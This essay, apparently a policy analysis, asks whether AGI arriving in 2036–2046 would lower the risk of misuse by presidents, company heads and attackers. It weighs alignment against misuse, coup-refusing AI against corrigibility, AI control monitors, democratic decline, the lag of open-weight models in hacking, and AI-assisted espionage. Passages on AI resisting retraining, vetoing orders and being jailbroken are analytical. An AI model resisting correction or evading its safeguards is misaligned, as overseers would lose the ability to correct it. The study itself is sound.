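A terrorist or dictator has little use for a model that nobody has trained to follow instructions, because he cannot get it to carry out a plan reliably. Training it to be helpful and honest removes that obstacle. Training it to be harmless is supposed to prevent misuse, but users keep finding prompts that get around this training, and a small amount of further training can undo it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore fear that developers will make AGI controllable without making it good at resisting misuse. "Constitutional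 AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that the method it introduced could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

How much a technique helps bad actors depends on their access to the model. Anyone who can use a chatbot can try to get around its safeguards with prompts. Retraining a model requires the developer's permission or a copy of the model, and representation engineering requires access to its inner workings. A company's developers have all of this access, and so does anyone who steals the model or downloads an open-weight one. The trade-off is therefore worst with the people who have the most access, who are also best placed to stage a coup.

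The evidence comes from today's language models and a few techniques, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion necessarily speculative. They do not think the trade-off is a reason to abandon alignment, because alignment might reduce takeover risk much more than it increases misuse.

Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, told Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He is relatively unworried about extinction from rogue AI and much more worried about a handful of companies with extremely powerful systems. He also supports a pause in AI development. Without one, halting alignment research would be very risky, because companies might build superintelligence anyway and have even less idea how to control it.

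### Friederich's objection to obedient AGI

The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that AGI should not be aligned to its operators. He calls AGI completely aligned if it tries to do whatever its operators want. A group with a monopoly or near-monopoly on such systems could therefore have far more power than any technology gives people today. He thinks someone would almost certainly use that power eventually to cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction or a permanent dystopia.

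Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on whom the AGI is aligned to. An AGI that served only its operators could ignore everyone else's interests, but no one would be left out if it gave weight to the interests of everyone who matters morally. They concede that this offers little protection in practice, since a developer could use the same training methods to give the AGI his own goals instead of everyone's.

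Friederich's argument concerns both who first gets obedient AGI and how long people have it. If there were a 2% chance each year that whoever controlled it would use it to cause a catastrophe, the chance over 50 years would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Even an admirable first holder might have a dangerous successor. If AGI arrived later, that would only postpone this danger, unless people used the delay to prevent anyone from getting such a monopoly.

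He suggests that liberal democracies should let AGI take shape as a social project over several generations. That would take longer than 10 to 20 years, so on his view, AGI in 2036 to 2046 would probably be too soon.

### Where the date matters

The table combines the two questions of whether the AI obeys and whether its holder would do grave harm.

| | The holder would do grave harm | The holder would not do grave harm |
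|---|---|---|
| The AI does what its holder wants | Misuse or a coup. A later date helps if it brings better holders or stronger limits on them. | No catastrophe at first. The date matters little until a worse person gains control. |
| The AI pursues goals of its own | A possible takeover. A later date helps if researchers use the time to solve alignment. | The same possible takeover. Extra research time is worth just as much. |

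The holder's character makes a difference only in the top row. Its importance therefore depends on how likely alignment is to succeed. Call that probability *a*, and let *h* be the chance that the holder would use an obedient AGI for a catastrophe. If a misaligned AGI always causes a catastrophe, the total chance is

(1 − *a*) + *a* × *h*.

Suppose that *a* is 50% for an early arrival, which matches Christiano's most reckless case, and that *h*, the chance of a harmful holder, is 20%. The total danger is then 60%. If ten more years of research raised *a* to 70% and *h* stayed at 20%, the danger would fall to 44%. If *h* doubled to 40% during the delay, the danger would be 58%, so waiting would still be worthwhile. It would stop being worthwhile once *h* passed about 43%.

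Someone who already expects alignment to succeed has less to gain from a delay. If *a* would rise only from 90% to 95%, the delay would become harmful once *h* rose from 20% to a little over 24%. Much of the disagreement about whether to fear bad actors or AI itself therefore comes from different estimates of how hard alignment is. People who agree about the character of today's company heads can still disagree about whether to hope for a delay.

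The formula treats the two probabilities as independent, but a reckless holder would lower both the chance of alignment and the chance of a good outcome afterwards. It also assumes that a delay helps alignment research. If AGI depends on an idea nobody has found yet, researchers might spend ten years learning to control language models and then face a system that works quite differently.

AGI between 2036 and 2046 would leave less time for research on controlling AI than AGI more than 30 years from now. But if researchers had solved most of the control problem by 2046, further decades would add little, and the character of whoever held AGI would matter more than the extra time.

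### An AI that refuses its holder

An AI system could follow lawful instructions but refuse to help its holder seize power, which would avoid both the misuse in the table's top row and the takeover in the bottom row. Current systems already do something similar on a small scale. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that GPT-4 resists giving harmful answers even when its developers ask for them. They expect an AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it.

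Developers could still retrain an AI system that refuses to help with a coup. Many safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, which means that people can correct a system's goals if the original training went wrong. But a chief executive or a president could use the same process to remove the refusal. Making the system resist all retraining would prevent this, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting a mistake in the system's values. Permanent refusals would therefore protect against misuse by whoever controls the system, but increase the danger of an AI takeover.

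One possible compromise is a system that refuses unlawful orders but accepts retraining approved by several independent bodies. A court, the legislature and the developer might all have to agree before anyone could change its refusals. This would work only if the holder could not bypass these bodies, for example by stealing a copy and retraining it in secret.

Some people would object that refusals give developers too much say. A company would decide which of an elected president's orders his own AI systems may carry out. It could also write strict rules for the government and exempt itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want companies to disclose enough about their training for outsiders to judge how they balance their own interests against those of users and the public. Publication would make an exception harder to hide, but voters would still have no control over a company's rules unless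 a legislature had approved them.

Others worry about giving AI too much say. Human soldiers have different views of an order, but copies of one model could all refuse or all obey, so a single mistake about the law would affect every unit in an army that ran on them. If AI systems also did most of the work of the courts, police and civil service, their refusal could paralyse a legitimate government.

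A related argument began in late 2026 over "handoverism", the plan to let AI systems take charge. Axios reported that rival executives were criticising a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, denied holding such a view. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* reproduces a statement in which Amodei wrote that people should not give up self-determination even if an autocrat could make better decisions, and that the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". Amodei distinguished governing from particular tasks that he often wants AI to do, such as driving a car or designing a drug.

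Mowshowitz accepts that most AI companies do not want a handover, but thinks they have no workable plan to avoid one. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and keep them from becoming dangerous. Mowshowitz says this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak does not know how to set one. Not building superintelligence is the only alternative that Mowshowitz does not consider worse than a handover.

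Refusing an order takes much less power than governing does, just as a soldier who declines to fire on a crowd does not take over the army. The comparison holds best if an AI system refuses only a short list of acts, such as helping to dissolve a legislature by force, and does nothing further against the person who gave the order. It weakens as the list grows, since a system that may withhold its work whenever it disapproves of a policy has something close to a veto.

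### Measures against both dangers

Some technical work might reduce the risk of a takeover without giving whoever holds the AI finer control over it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when someone gives it unusual or hostile inputs. They also see promise in AI control, which tries to stop a system from doing damage even if it is misaligned, for example by monitoring and restricting it. But developers could not easily redirect a perfectly robust system if they had given it the wrong goals.

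They are more hopeful about laws and institutions. Governments could reduce the pressure to race, require outside experts to assess systems before release, and make companies liable for the harm their systems cause. They could also make developers submit a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and make suppliers of computing power verify their customers' identities. These measures could catch both a developer who is careless about alignment and one who is planning a coup.

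Publishing a model's weights would weaken a monopoly and help attackers. It would also have mixed effects on the risk of a takeover, because independent researchers could study the model but anyone could run it without safeguards. Extra government money for alignment research involves the same trade-off as the techniques it pays for.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover. No law could restrain a powerful enough system once it starts acting against humanity, so rules against a takeover have to work before anyone runs such a system. Rules against misuse could still work once the system is running, if someone other than whoever holds it has the power to enforce them.

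## Whether the holders of 2036 to 2046 would be better than today's

If developers solve alignment, delaying AGI protects people from bad actors only if better people end up controlling it or there are stronger limits on what they can do. Some of today's most powerful people will have left office by 2036. Others could still be in charge, and the institutions that restrain them may be weaker than they are now.

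### Presidents

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord divides one of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts by US presidential term. Kokotajlo gave AI that matches top human experts at virtually all intellectual work a 28% chance of arriving in the present term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. So even a leading advocate of short timelines thought AGI had a 72% chance of arriving after Donald Trump's term. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier, which makes arrival in the present term more likely but still leaves a substantial chance that a successor would be in office when AGI arrives.

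Someone who fears Trump in particular would gain a lot from a delay until January 2029, but little from a further delay until 2036. Suppose they put the chance that he would abuse AGI at 30%, and the chance for a typical president at 10%. Moving AGI from 2028 to 2030 would cut the risk by two-thirds. Moving it from 2030 to 2040 would change nothing unless presidents in general became better or faced stronger limits. Turnover helps only if the current holder is unusually bad, because the successor to a typical president will probably be no better.

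If AGI arrived between 2036 and 2046, the US president would be the winner of the 2032, 2036, 2040 or 2044 election, and nobody can predict who those winners will be. The 2028 winner is only slightly easier to predict. Herd (2026), in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, argues that the 2028 winner could be decisive because careful forecasts put much of the probability of AGI between 2029 and 2033, and because a president can slow AI companies without waiting for Congress.

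A commenter on Herd's post listed the leading contenders for the presidency in 2028 with their odds on prediction markets. JD Vance had a 22% chance, Marco Rubio and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had 13% each, Jon Ossoff had 11% and Gavin Newsom 9%. According to the commenter, Vance has read the AI 2027 scenario but tends to dismiss safety concerns, while Ocasio-Cortez wants to ban new data centres even though she regards AI as a bubble. These differences matter for how cautiously companies would build AGI, but they are little help in predicting who would refuse to abuse it. Herd accepts that a president who took control of AI might concentrate power, but argues that this makes it more important to elect a trustworthy one. That is good advice for the 2028 election, but that election won't decide who is president in 2040.

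### Rulers and company heads without term limits

Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, and the country abolished its presidential term limit in 2018. He will be 83 in 2036 and 93 in 2046, so somebody else will probably hold his office for at least part of that period. But the Communist Party would still choose his successor, so a new leader would not necessarily face stronger limits.

Autocrats can last for decades. Ali Khamenei ruled Iran for more than 36 years, and Nicolás Maduro ruled Venezuela for almost 13. These are famous cases, and the average would be shorter if it included every failed strongman. Removing an autocrat doesn't guarantee a better government. Staff of Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, mention the removal of both men in HeraldNet's *It’s a free country — for 21 percent of the world* (2026), but still call the outlook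 for democracy highly uncertain.

The heads of AI companies are much younger than Xi. In 2036 Sam Altman will turn 51, Mark Zuckerberg 52, Dario Amodei 53, Demis Hassabis 60 and Elon Musk 65. All of them could still be working in 2046.

Shareholders could not vote out some of these leaders. Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares, and Musk has similar control of SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI. The founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes at Google's parent company, so other shareholders could not force out Hassabis against their wishes. Altman and Amodei have less formal protection. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints its board, and at Anthropic a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the directors. But Altman's return within days of his dismissal in 2023 suggests that a board's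 formal power may not be enough to remove a leader for good.

Company heads can also keep their jobs but lose their importance. If an investment bubble bursts or a rival finds a better method, Zuckerberg could still control Meta in 2040 but have no leading AI system. A delay would therefore guarantee new presidents as long as the constitution holds, make new autocrats likely, and replace company heads only if they fail, retire or fall behind.

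### The decline of democracy

The next president will inherit whatever limits on presidential power the present one leaves in place. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate such limits in almost every country. Its Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, covers the quality of elections, freedom of expression and association, civil liberties, the rule of law, and how well courts and legislatures can restrain the government.

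The US score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). Most of the fall came in 2025, when the country dropped from 20th to 51st place out of 179. V-Dem still classifies the United States as a democracy, but for the first time in more than 50 years, not as a liberal democracy. Viktor Orbán took more than four years to cause a similar decline in Hungary, and Narendra Modi took about a decade in India.

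The score for Congress's ability to restrain the president fell most, from 0.86 in 2024 to 0.61 in 2025, while the score for the courts fell from 0.90 to 0.84. The election ratings did not change because V-Dem updates them only in election years, so the 2025 figures still describe the 2024 election.

Freedom House found a milder decline. L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026) reports that the United States received 81 points out of 100, its lowest score since the scale began in 2002, but was still rated free. The country had lost 12 points over two decades, under both Republican and Democratic administrations, which is a reason to doubt that the problem will disappear when one president leaves.

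Both organisations report a worldwide decline as well. V-Dem counted 44 countries becoming less democratic in 2025 and 18 becoming more so, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005. Freedom House found that 54 countries lost freedom in 2025 and 35 gained it, the 20th year in a row of overall decline. The share of people living in countries it rates free fell from 46% in 2005 to 21%. Much of that drop came when Freedom House downgraded India to "partly free" in 2021.

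Other political scientists are less pessimistic. Kaufman (2025) cites Daniel Treisman's finding that the share of countries that are liberal democracies fell from 24% to 19% after 2010, but the share that are democracies of any kind was near a record high. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked at more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggested that the experts who rate countries may have become gloomier.

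That is a good reason to distrust small changes in the global average. It is a weaker objection to the US figures for 2025, because the report also lists specific events. For example, Trump dismissed the independent inspectors general at 17 or more agencies, whose job is to investigate wrongdoing inside government departments. If AGI arrived by 2031, a president could have it before anyone had rebuilt these checks. Whether the checks would be stronger by 2036 depends on how often countries recover.

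### How often countries recover

V-Dem's researchers call a substantial loss of democracy autocratization. They call it a U-turn if the country starts becoming more democratic again within five years of the end of the decline. Nord (2025) counts 198 periods of autocratization between 1900 and 2023, and 102 of them (52%) ended in U-turns. The 198 include periods in which existing autocracies became harsher.

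A January 2025 policy brief from V-Dem examines 99 cases since 1900 in which a democracy began to decline. In about 80% of them, the country became an autocracy. Since 1994, about half of the countries where this happened have restored democracy.

But many of these recoveries are short. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, studied countries that had gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back since 1994, and found that almost none sustained the recovery. AlterNet's *Still 'at risk'* reports that in 19 of 21 cases, the country's democracy score fell again within five years. In an interview for Spokane Public Radio's *After backsliding democracy often comes back weaker and more fragile* (2026), Nic Cheeseman warned against complacency about countries that recover.

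| What happened | Period | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A democracy in decline became an autocracy | 1900–2023 | About 80% | V-Dem |
| A democracy in decline became an autocracy | 1994–2023 | 41 of 49 cases with a known outcome | V-Dem |
| Democracy returned in a U-turn after breaking down | 1994–2023 | 54% of breakdowns | V-Dem |
| A recovered democracy declined again within five years | Since 1994 | 19 of 21 | AlterNet |

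The two groups' findings are compatible because one group studied whether democracy returned and the other studied whether it lasted. A lower score doesn't always mean a new dictatorship, so the second result is also less bleak than it looks. In Zambia, one of the worse cases, a 2021 election brought in a new president and restored democracy by 2022. His government then attacked the press and the opposition's rights, and V-Dem classed the country as an autocracy again in 2025.

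Bianchi and colleagues partly blame the incentives of new governments, which often prefer to keep the extra powers their predecessors took. Even a president who enters office in 2033 or 2037 with better intentions would have to give up powers that earlier presidents had accumulated, and AGI would make those powers far more valuable.

V-Dem dates the American decline from 2024. In the successful recoveries it studied, countries stopped the decline after about four years on average and reversed it after about six. On that schedule, the United States would stop declining in about 2028 and be recovering by 2030. According to the policy brief, a reversal is "close to impossible" if the decline lasts more than ten years, with Bolivia the only possible exception. The ten-year mark is 2034, so by 2036 the United States would probably either have recovered or have settled into a much less democratic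 system. If AGI arrived between 2029 and 2031, the outcome would still be open.

A delay would therefore do more to make the outcome depend on American politics than to improve the odds of better holders. If AGI arrives in 2040, the United States could have strong courts and a watchful Congress, or a single party could have held power for 15 years. The historical rates don't show which is more likely, because few of the countries in the data were as rich as the United States or had been democracies for as long, and V-Dem notes that a strong judiciary and more democratic experience make a breakdown less likely.

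These rates are an even poorer guide to what would happen after AGI. Countries have usually recovered through elections, independent courts, united opposition parties and mass protests. A ruler with an obedient AI workforce would depend less on the officials and soldiers whom opposition movements try to win over. If AGI arrived while a country was an autocracy, its chance of recovery would probably be far below 54%.

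### Whether power attracts the wrong people in any decade

The argument for delay also assumes that the character of those who hold powerful AI depends partly on when it arrives. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann give reasons to doubt this in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They focus on people with strong tendencies towards narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for personal advantage). They cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples, and argue that such people are more likely than others to seek power and to win it, because they are willing to lie, betray allies and use violence.

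Contests for power would favour unscrupulous people in 2040 as much as in 2029. Even a small advantage could compound over a career. If an unscrupulous candidate is 10% more likely than an honest one to win each promotion, after ten promotions he is about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as likely to have reached the top.

Research on ordinary leaders suggests that psychopathic tendencies give people only a small advantage in gaining power. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) combined results from 92 samples in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* and found that people with more of these tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective once they did. Few of the people in such studies run countries or giant companies, so the finding is weak evidence about dictators, but it counts against the idea that most people at the top are psychopaths.

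A later arrival of AGI might still affect who controls it in two ways. The founders of OpenAI and DeepMind started their companies when most people thought AGI was far off, so the jobs offered less power than they do now. By 2036 anyone who wants to dominate others will know how much power comes with running a leading AI company, and more such people may compete for the job. Journalists, investors and governments will also know, and may examine candidates more carefully. It is unclear which effect would be stronger, and neither supports a confident prediction that the later holders will be kinder.

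The second influence is political instability. Althaus and Baumann want to prevent revolutions and coups partly because these give malevolent people a chance to take power. Ord thinks increasingly powerful AI could push unemployment into double digits by 2035, even before AI transforms the world. If he is right, the years before a later AGI could be unusually good for demagogues. A fast early arrival would leave less time for such unrest to change who is in power.

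Althaus and Baumann also propose hard-to-cheat tests for malevolent traits, which could help screen candidates for the most powerful jobs. Extra time would help researchers develop them. But an elected president or a company founder with most of the votes would not have to take one, and a government could misuse the tests to disqualify its opponents. If sadists are unusually likely to become dictators, that also seems to weaken Scott Alexander's hope that a secure dictator would have no reason for brutality except sadism.

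### The rules in force

People do not reliably get better over time, so the case for waiting depends mainly on better rules. Several rules now apply to AI companies, but they are aimed more at accidents and outside attackers than at the companies' owners.

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An honest auditor might discover that a chief executive had tampered with a model, but a board committee is a weak check on someone who controls the votes that elect the board. Trump also said he would choose the person who oversees the accord,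 so it puts no independent limit on the White House.

California has a binding law, SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025 after vetoing a stricter bill the year before. According to a commenter on Herd's post, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish their safety plans and release information about each model before deploying it. They must also report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, and may not punish whistleblowers. The heavier duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, or about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest of those companies.

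SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could lead to about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in certain ways. These include expert help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks that AI carries out by itself, and a model escaping its developer's control. A chief executive secretly training a model to obey him would not fit this list well, because the model would still be under its developer's control and there might be no deaths. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

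New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It also focuses on published safety plans and prompt incident reports. These state laws would help the public learn about dangerous models, but they do not divide control over a model among several people.

The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order a developer to withdraw one from the European market, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But these powers mainly cover models that companies put on the market, so a chief executive could do most of his plotting with an unreleased model. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the ones a president would most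 need for a coup.

### What stronger limits would need

A law to restrain a company head would have to cover what happens inside the company before a product goes on sale. It could require the audits and protections against tampering that Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends, even for models the company never releases. SB 53's whistleblower protection is a useful start, but it will help less as AI systems replace the employees who might speak up.

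Restraining a president is harder, because he commands the agencies that would enforce the law. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), by Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Harvard, describes how AI could weaken limits on governments. Lawmakers wrote those limits before a government could identify anonymous critics automatically, watch the whole population, or make millions of decisions about individuals without human officials. Congress and the courts have also been slower than the executive branch to adapt to AI.

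Barak doubts that well-behaved AI would solve this. A system in a secret military facility has only the information its users give it, so it might not realise that its work is part of a seizure of power. Military users will also want systems that follow predictable rules and seldom refuse. He also considers it undemocratic for a company to build a system that leaks state secrets whenever it disapproves of the government's actions.

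Barak would rather use AI to watch the government. An AI monitor could read every document in a department, so officials could not hide wrongdoing among millions of pages. It could also see more secret material than a human inspector could, because its memory can be erased afterwards. He wants legislators, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI systems too. He works for a company that sells such systems, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but he is right that a Congress without good AI could not keep up with a president who had it.

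Better information is useful only if somebody acts on it. Nord and colleagues report that the score for how well Congress oversees the executive fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 4. In 2025 Trump signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor subjects. Even if an AI monitor sent Congress perfect evidence of an illegal order, Congress might not respond. So a stronger Congress may matter more than any new law about AI.

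Ten or twenty years is long enough to build a great deal. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance", and Ord did not know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete to hire them. Public opinion also favours regulation. Herd cites a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which found that people worried about AI outnumbered those excited about it by three to one, and that about ten times as many people preferred mandatory safety standards as preferred no regulation.

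This support may not be deep. A commenter on Herd's post replied that when pollsters ask voters to name the most important issue, AI does not appear on the list. Ord says that people who warn about catastrophic risks could lose influence if many years pass without the transformation they predicted. Voters' anger about lost jobs might also lead to laws that protect jobs but leave command over military AI unchanged.

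Uncertainty about who will have AGI could make the most important limits, those on the presidency, easier to pass. A president can veto limits on his own office, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. He has less reason to veto limits that begin after he leaves. If AGI is likely to arrive in 2040, neither party knows whether its own president or an opponent will have it, so both would benefit from limits. If everyone expects AGI before January 2029, the president's party knows who will have it and has much less reason to agree. This opportunity lasts only while AGI still seems far away, so Congress would have to act well before 2036.

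## How fast dangerous abilities spread, and whether defences keep up

Limits on presidents and company heads would do little to stop terrorists and criminals. These groups usually have to wait until a strong model goes on sale, leaks or is matched by an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The danger they pose depends on how long that takes and what everyone else does in the meantime.

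### The adaptation buffer

One defence is to keep dangerous AI away from attackers permanently. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that this would fail and would also restrict everyone's freedom. Governments can track the most capable models at any given time, because building them takes a huge number of chips. But an attacker only needs a model that is capable enough for the attack, such as one that can help a novice hack a power grid, and more people can afford to train such a model as costs fall. She says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today will often run on a gaming chip within a couple of years.

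She compares this to a world in which bomb-makers need less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, even real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, and governments could enforce them only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

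Toner would rather use the delay to prepare. She calls the delay between the most capable models and the widely available ones an adaptation buffer, during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences against it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They wanted more work on reducing the harm an ability does once it has spread.

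Suppose open-weight models gain a dangerous ability four months after the first closed model does, and a defence takes 24 months to build. If work on the defence starts when the closed model appears, attackers will have the ability for 20 months before the defence is ready. That gap would be 20 months whether the closed model appeared in 2028 or 2040.

Governments and companies could shorten the exposure by delaying the spread of the ability, or by forecasting the ability earlier so that work on the defence starts before any model has it. Suppose that work takes *D* months, the forecast comes *W* months before the first model has the ability, and open-weight models gain it *L* months after the first model. The exposure then lasts *D* − *W* − *L* months, or zero if that is negative.

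| Time to build the defence | Warning before the first model | Lag of open-weight models | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | None | 4 months | 20 months |
| 24 months | 12 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 24 months | 12 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 24 months | 12 months | 12 months | None |

An extra month of warning is as useful as an extra month of delay, and it doesn't require control over anyone's models, but it helps only if somebody acts on it. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that can help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had judged its models close to being able to do this. She suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring disease more widely, though she says she is no expert on biosecurity. In 2026, an open letter cited in *An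 Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) was still calling for mandatory DNA screening.

The buffer could also fail. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive at once. If each new ability left society exposed for 20 months, society would face one or two open threats at any time if a new ability appeared every year, and six or seven if one appeared every three months. There might also be no buffer if somebody found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

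### How far behind open-weight models are

The four-month lag in the example comes from an estimate that Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published in May 2026. They used an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

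Four months is best read as a low estimate of the general lag, partly because Edwards and Emberson used a lenient standard. They recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required a higher actual score, the lag grew to six months. The average difference was eight points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and companies do not always release their best closed models.

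The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about furniture assembly on which open-weight models are about seven months behind. For anyone worried about attackers, hacking is a more useful measure. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published results for two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

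The institute gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. The institute also tested whether models could carry out a long attack by themselves on simulated company networks. On one that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. These results give an overall estimated lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

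No staff or software actively defended the simulated networks, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-defended company. But the testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, which may be slightly more capable than they seemed. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed models, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight.

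It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking in general. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap has grown slightly on its index. But UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using outside data, describes a gap that narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. All these estimates are under a year.

The most dangerous abilities may take longer to spread. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had observed. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, they would match these two between August and November. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and TechInformed confirms that the company later published the weights. The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)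 compared Kimi K3 with the strongest closed models, whose safeguards the testers had switched off.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Success at the most severe kind of software attack | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the frontier. It completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and the two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. In the summer of 2026, defenders therefore still had a buffer against the most advanced hacking, but the buffer against attacks on poorly protected organisations was largely gone.

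A state or criminal group that stole a closed model would not have to wait for an open-weight model to match it.

### Misuse by criminals and states

Attackers have already used commercial AI systems to hack organisations. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demand money for not publishing it. In November Anthropic reported an espionage campaign, which it attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few of them.

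Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work in the espionage campaign, with people stepping in for a handful of important decisions. The AI sometimes made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret. These figures come from Anthropic, whose product the spies used, and outsiders have not been able to check most of them.

AI helped the two attackers in different ways. A state that spies on foreign companies already has skilled hackers, so AI mainly let it attack more targets with fewer people. The criminal seems to have attacked organisations largely alone, which would normally take a team. Anthropic could detect both attackers and ban their accounts because they were using a model on its servers. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI company would have seen what they were doing.

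### The biology trial

AI can do most of the work of hacking because it happens on a computer. A biological attack also requires laboratory skill, and test scores are a poor guide to whether AI can supply it. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI could help beginners do the laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

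In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to complete tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

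Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial gives only a very rough estimate of AI's effect, with a statistical range from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

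The results showed some signs of a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, more people reached the step with AI than without it. In a later analysis of all the tasks pooled together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit from those models is therefore unlikely, but a doubling is possible. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

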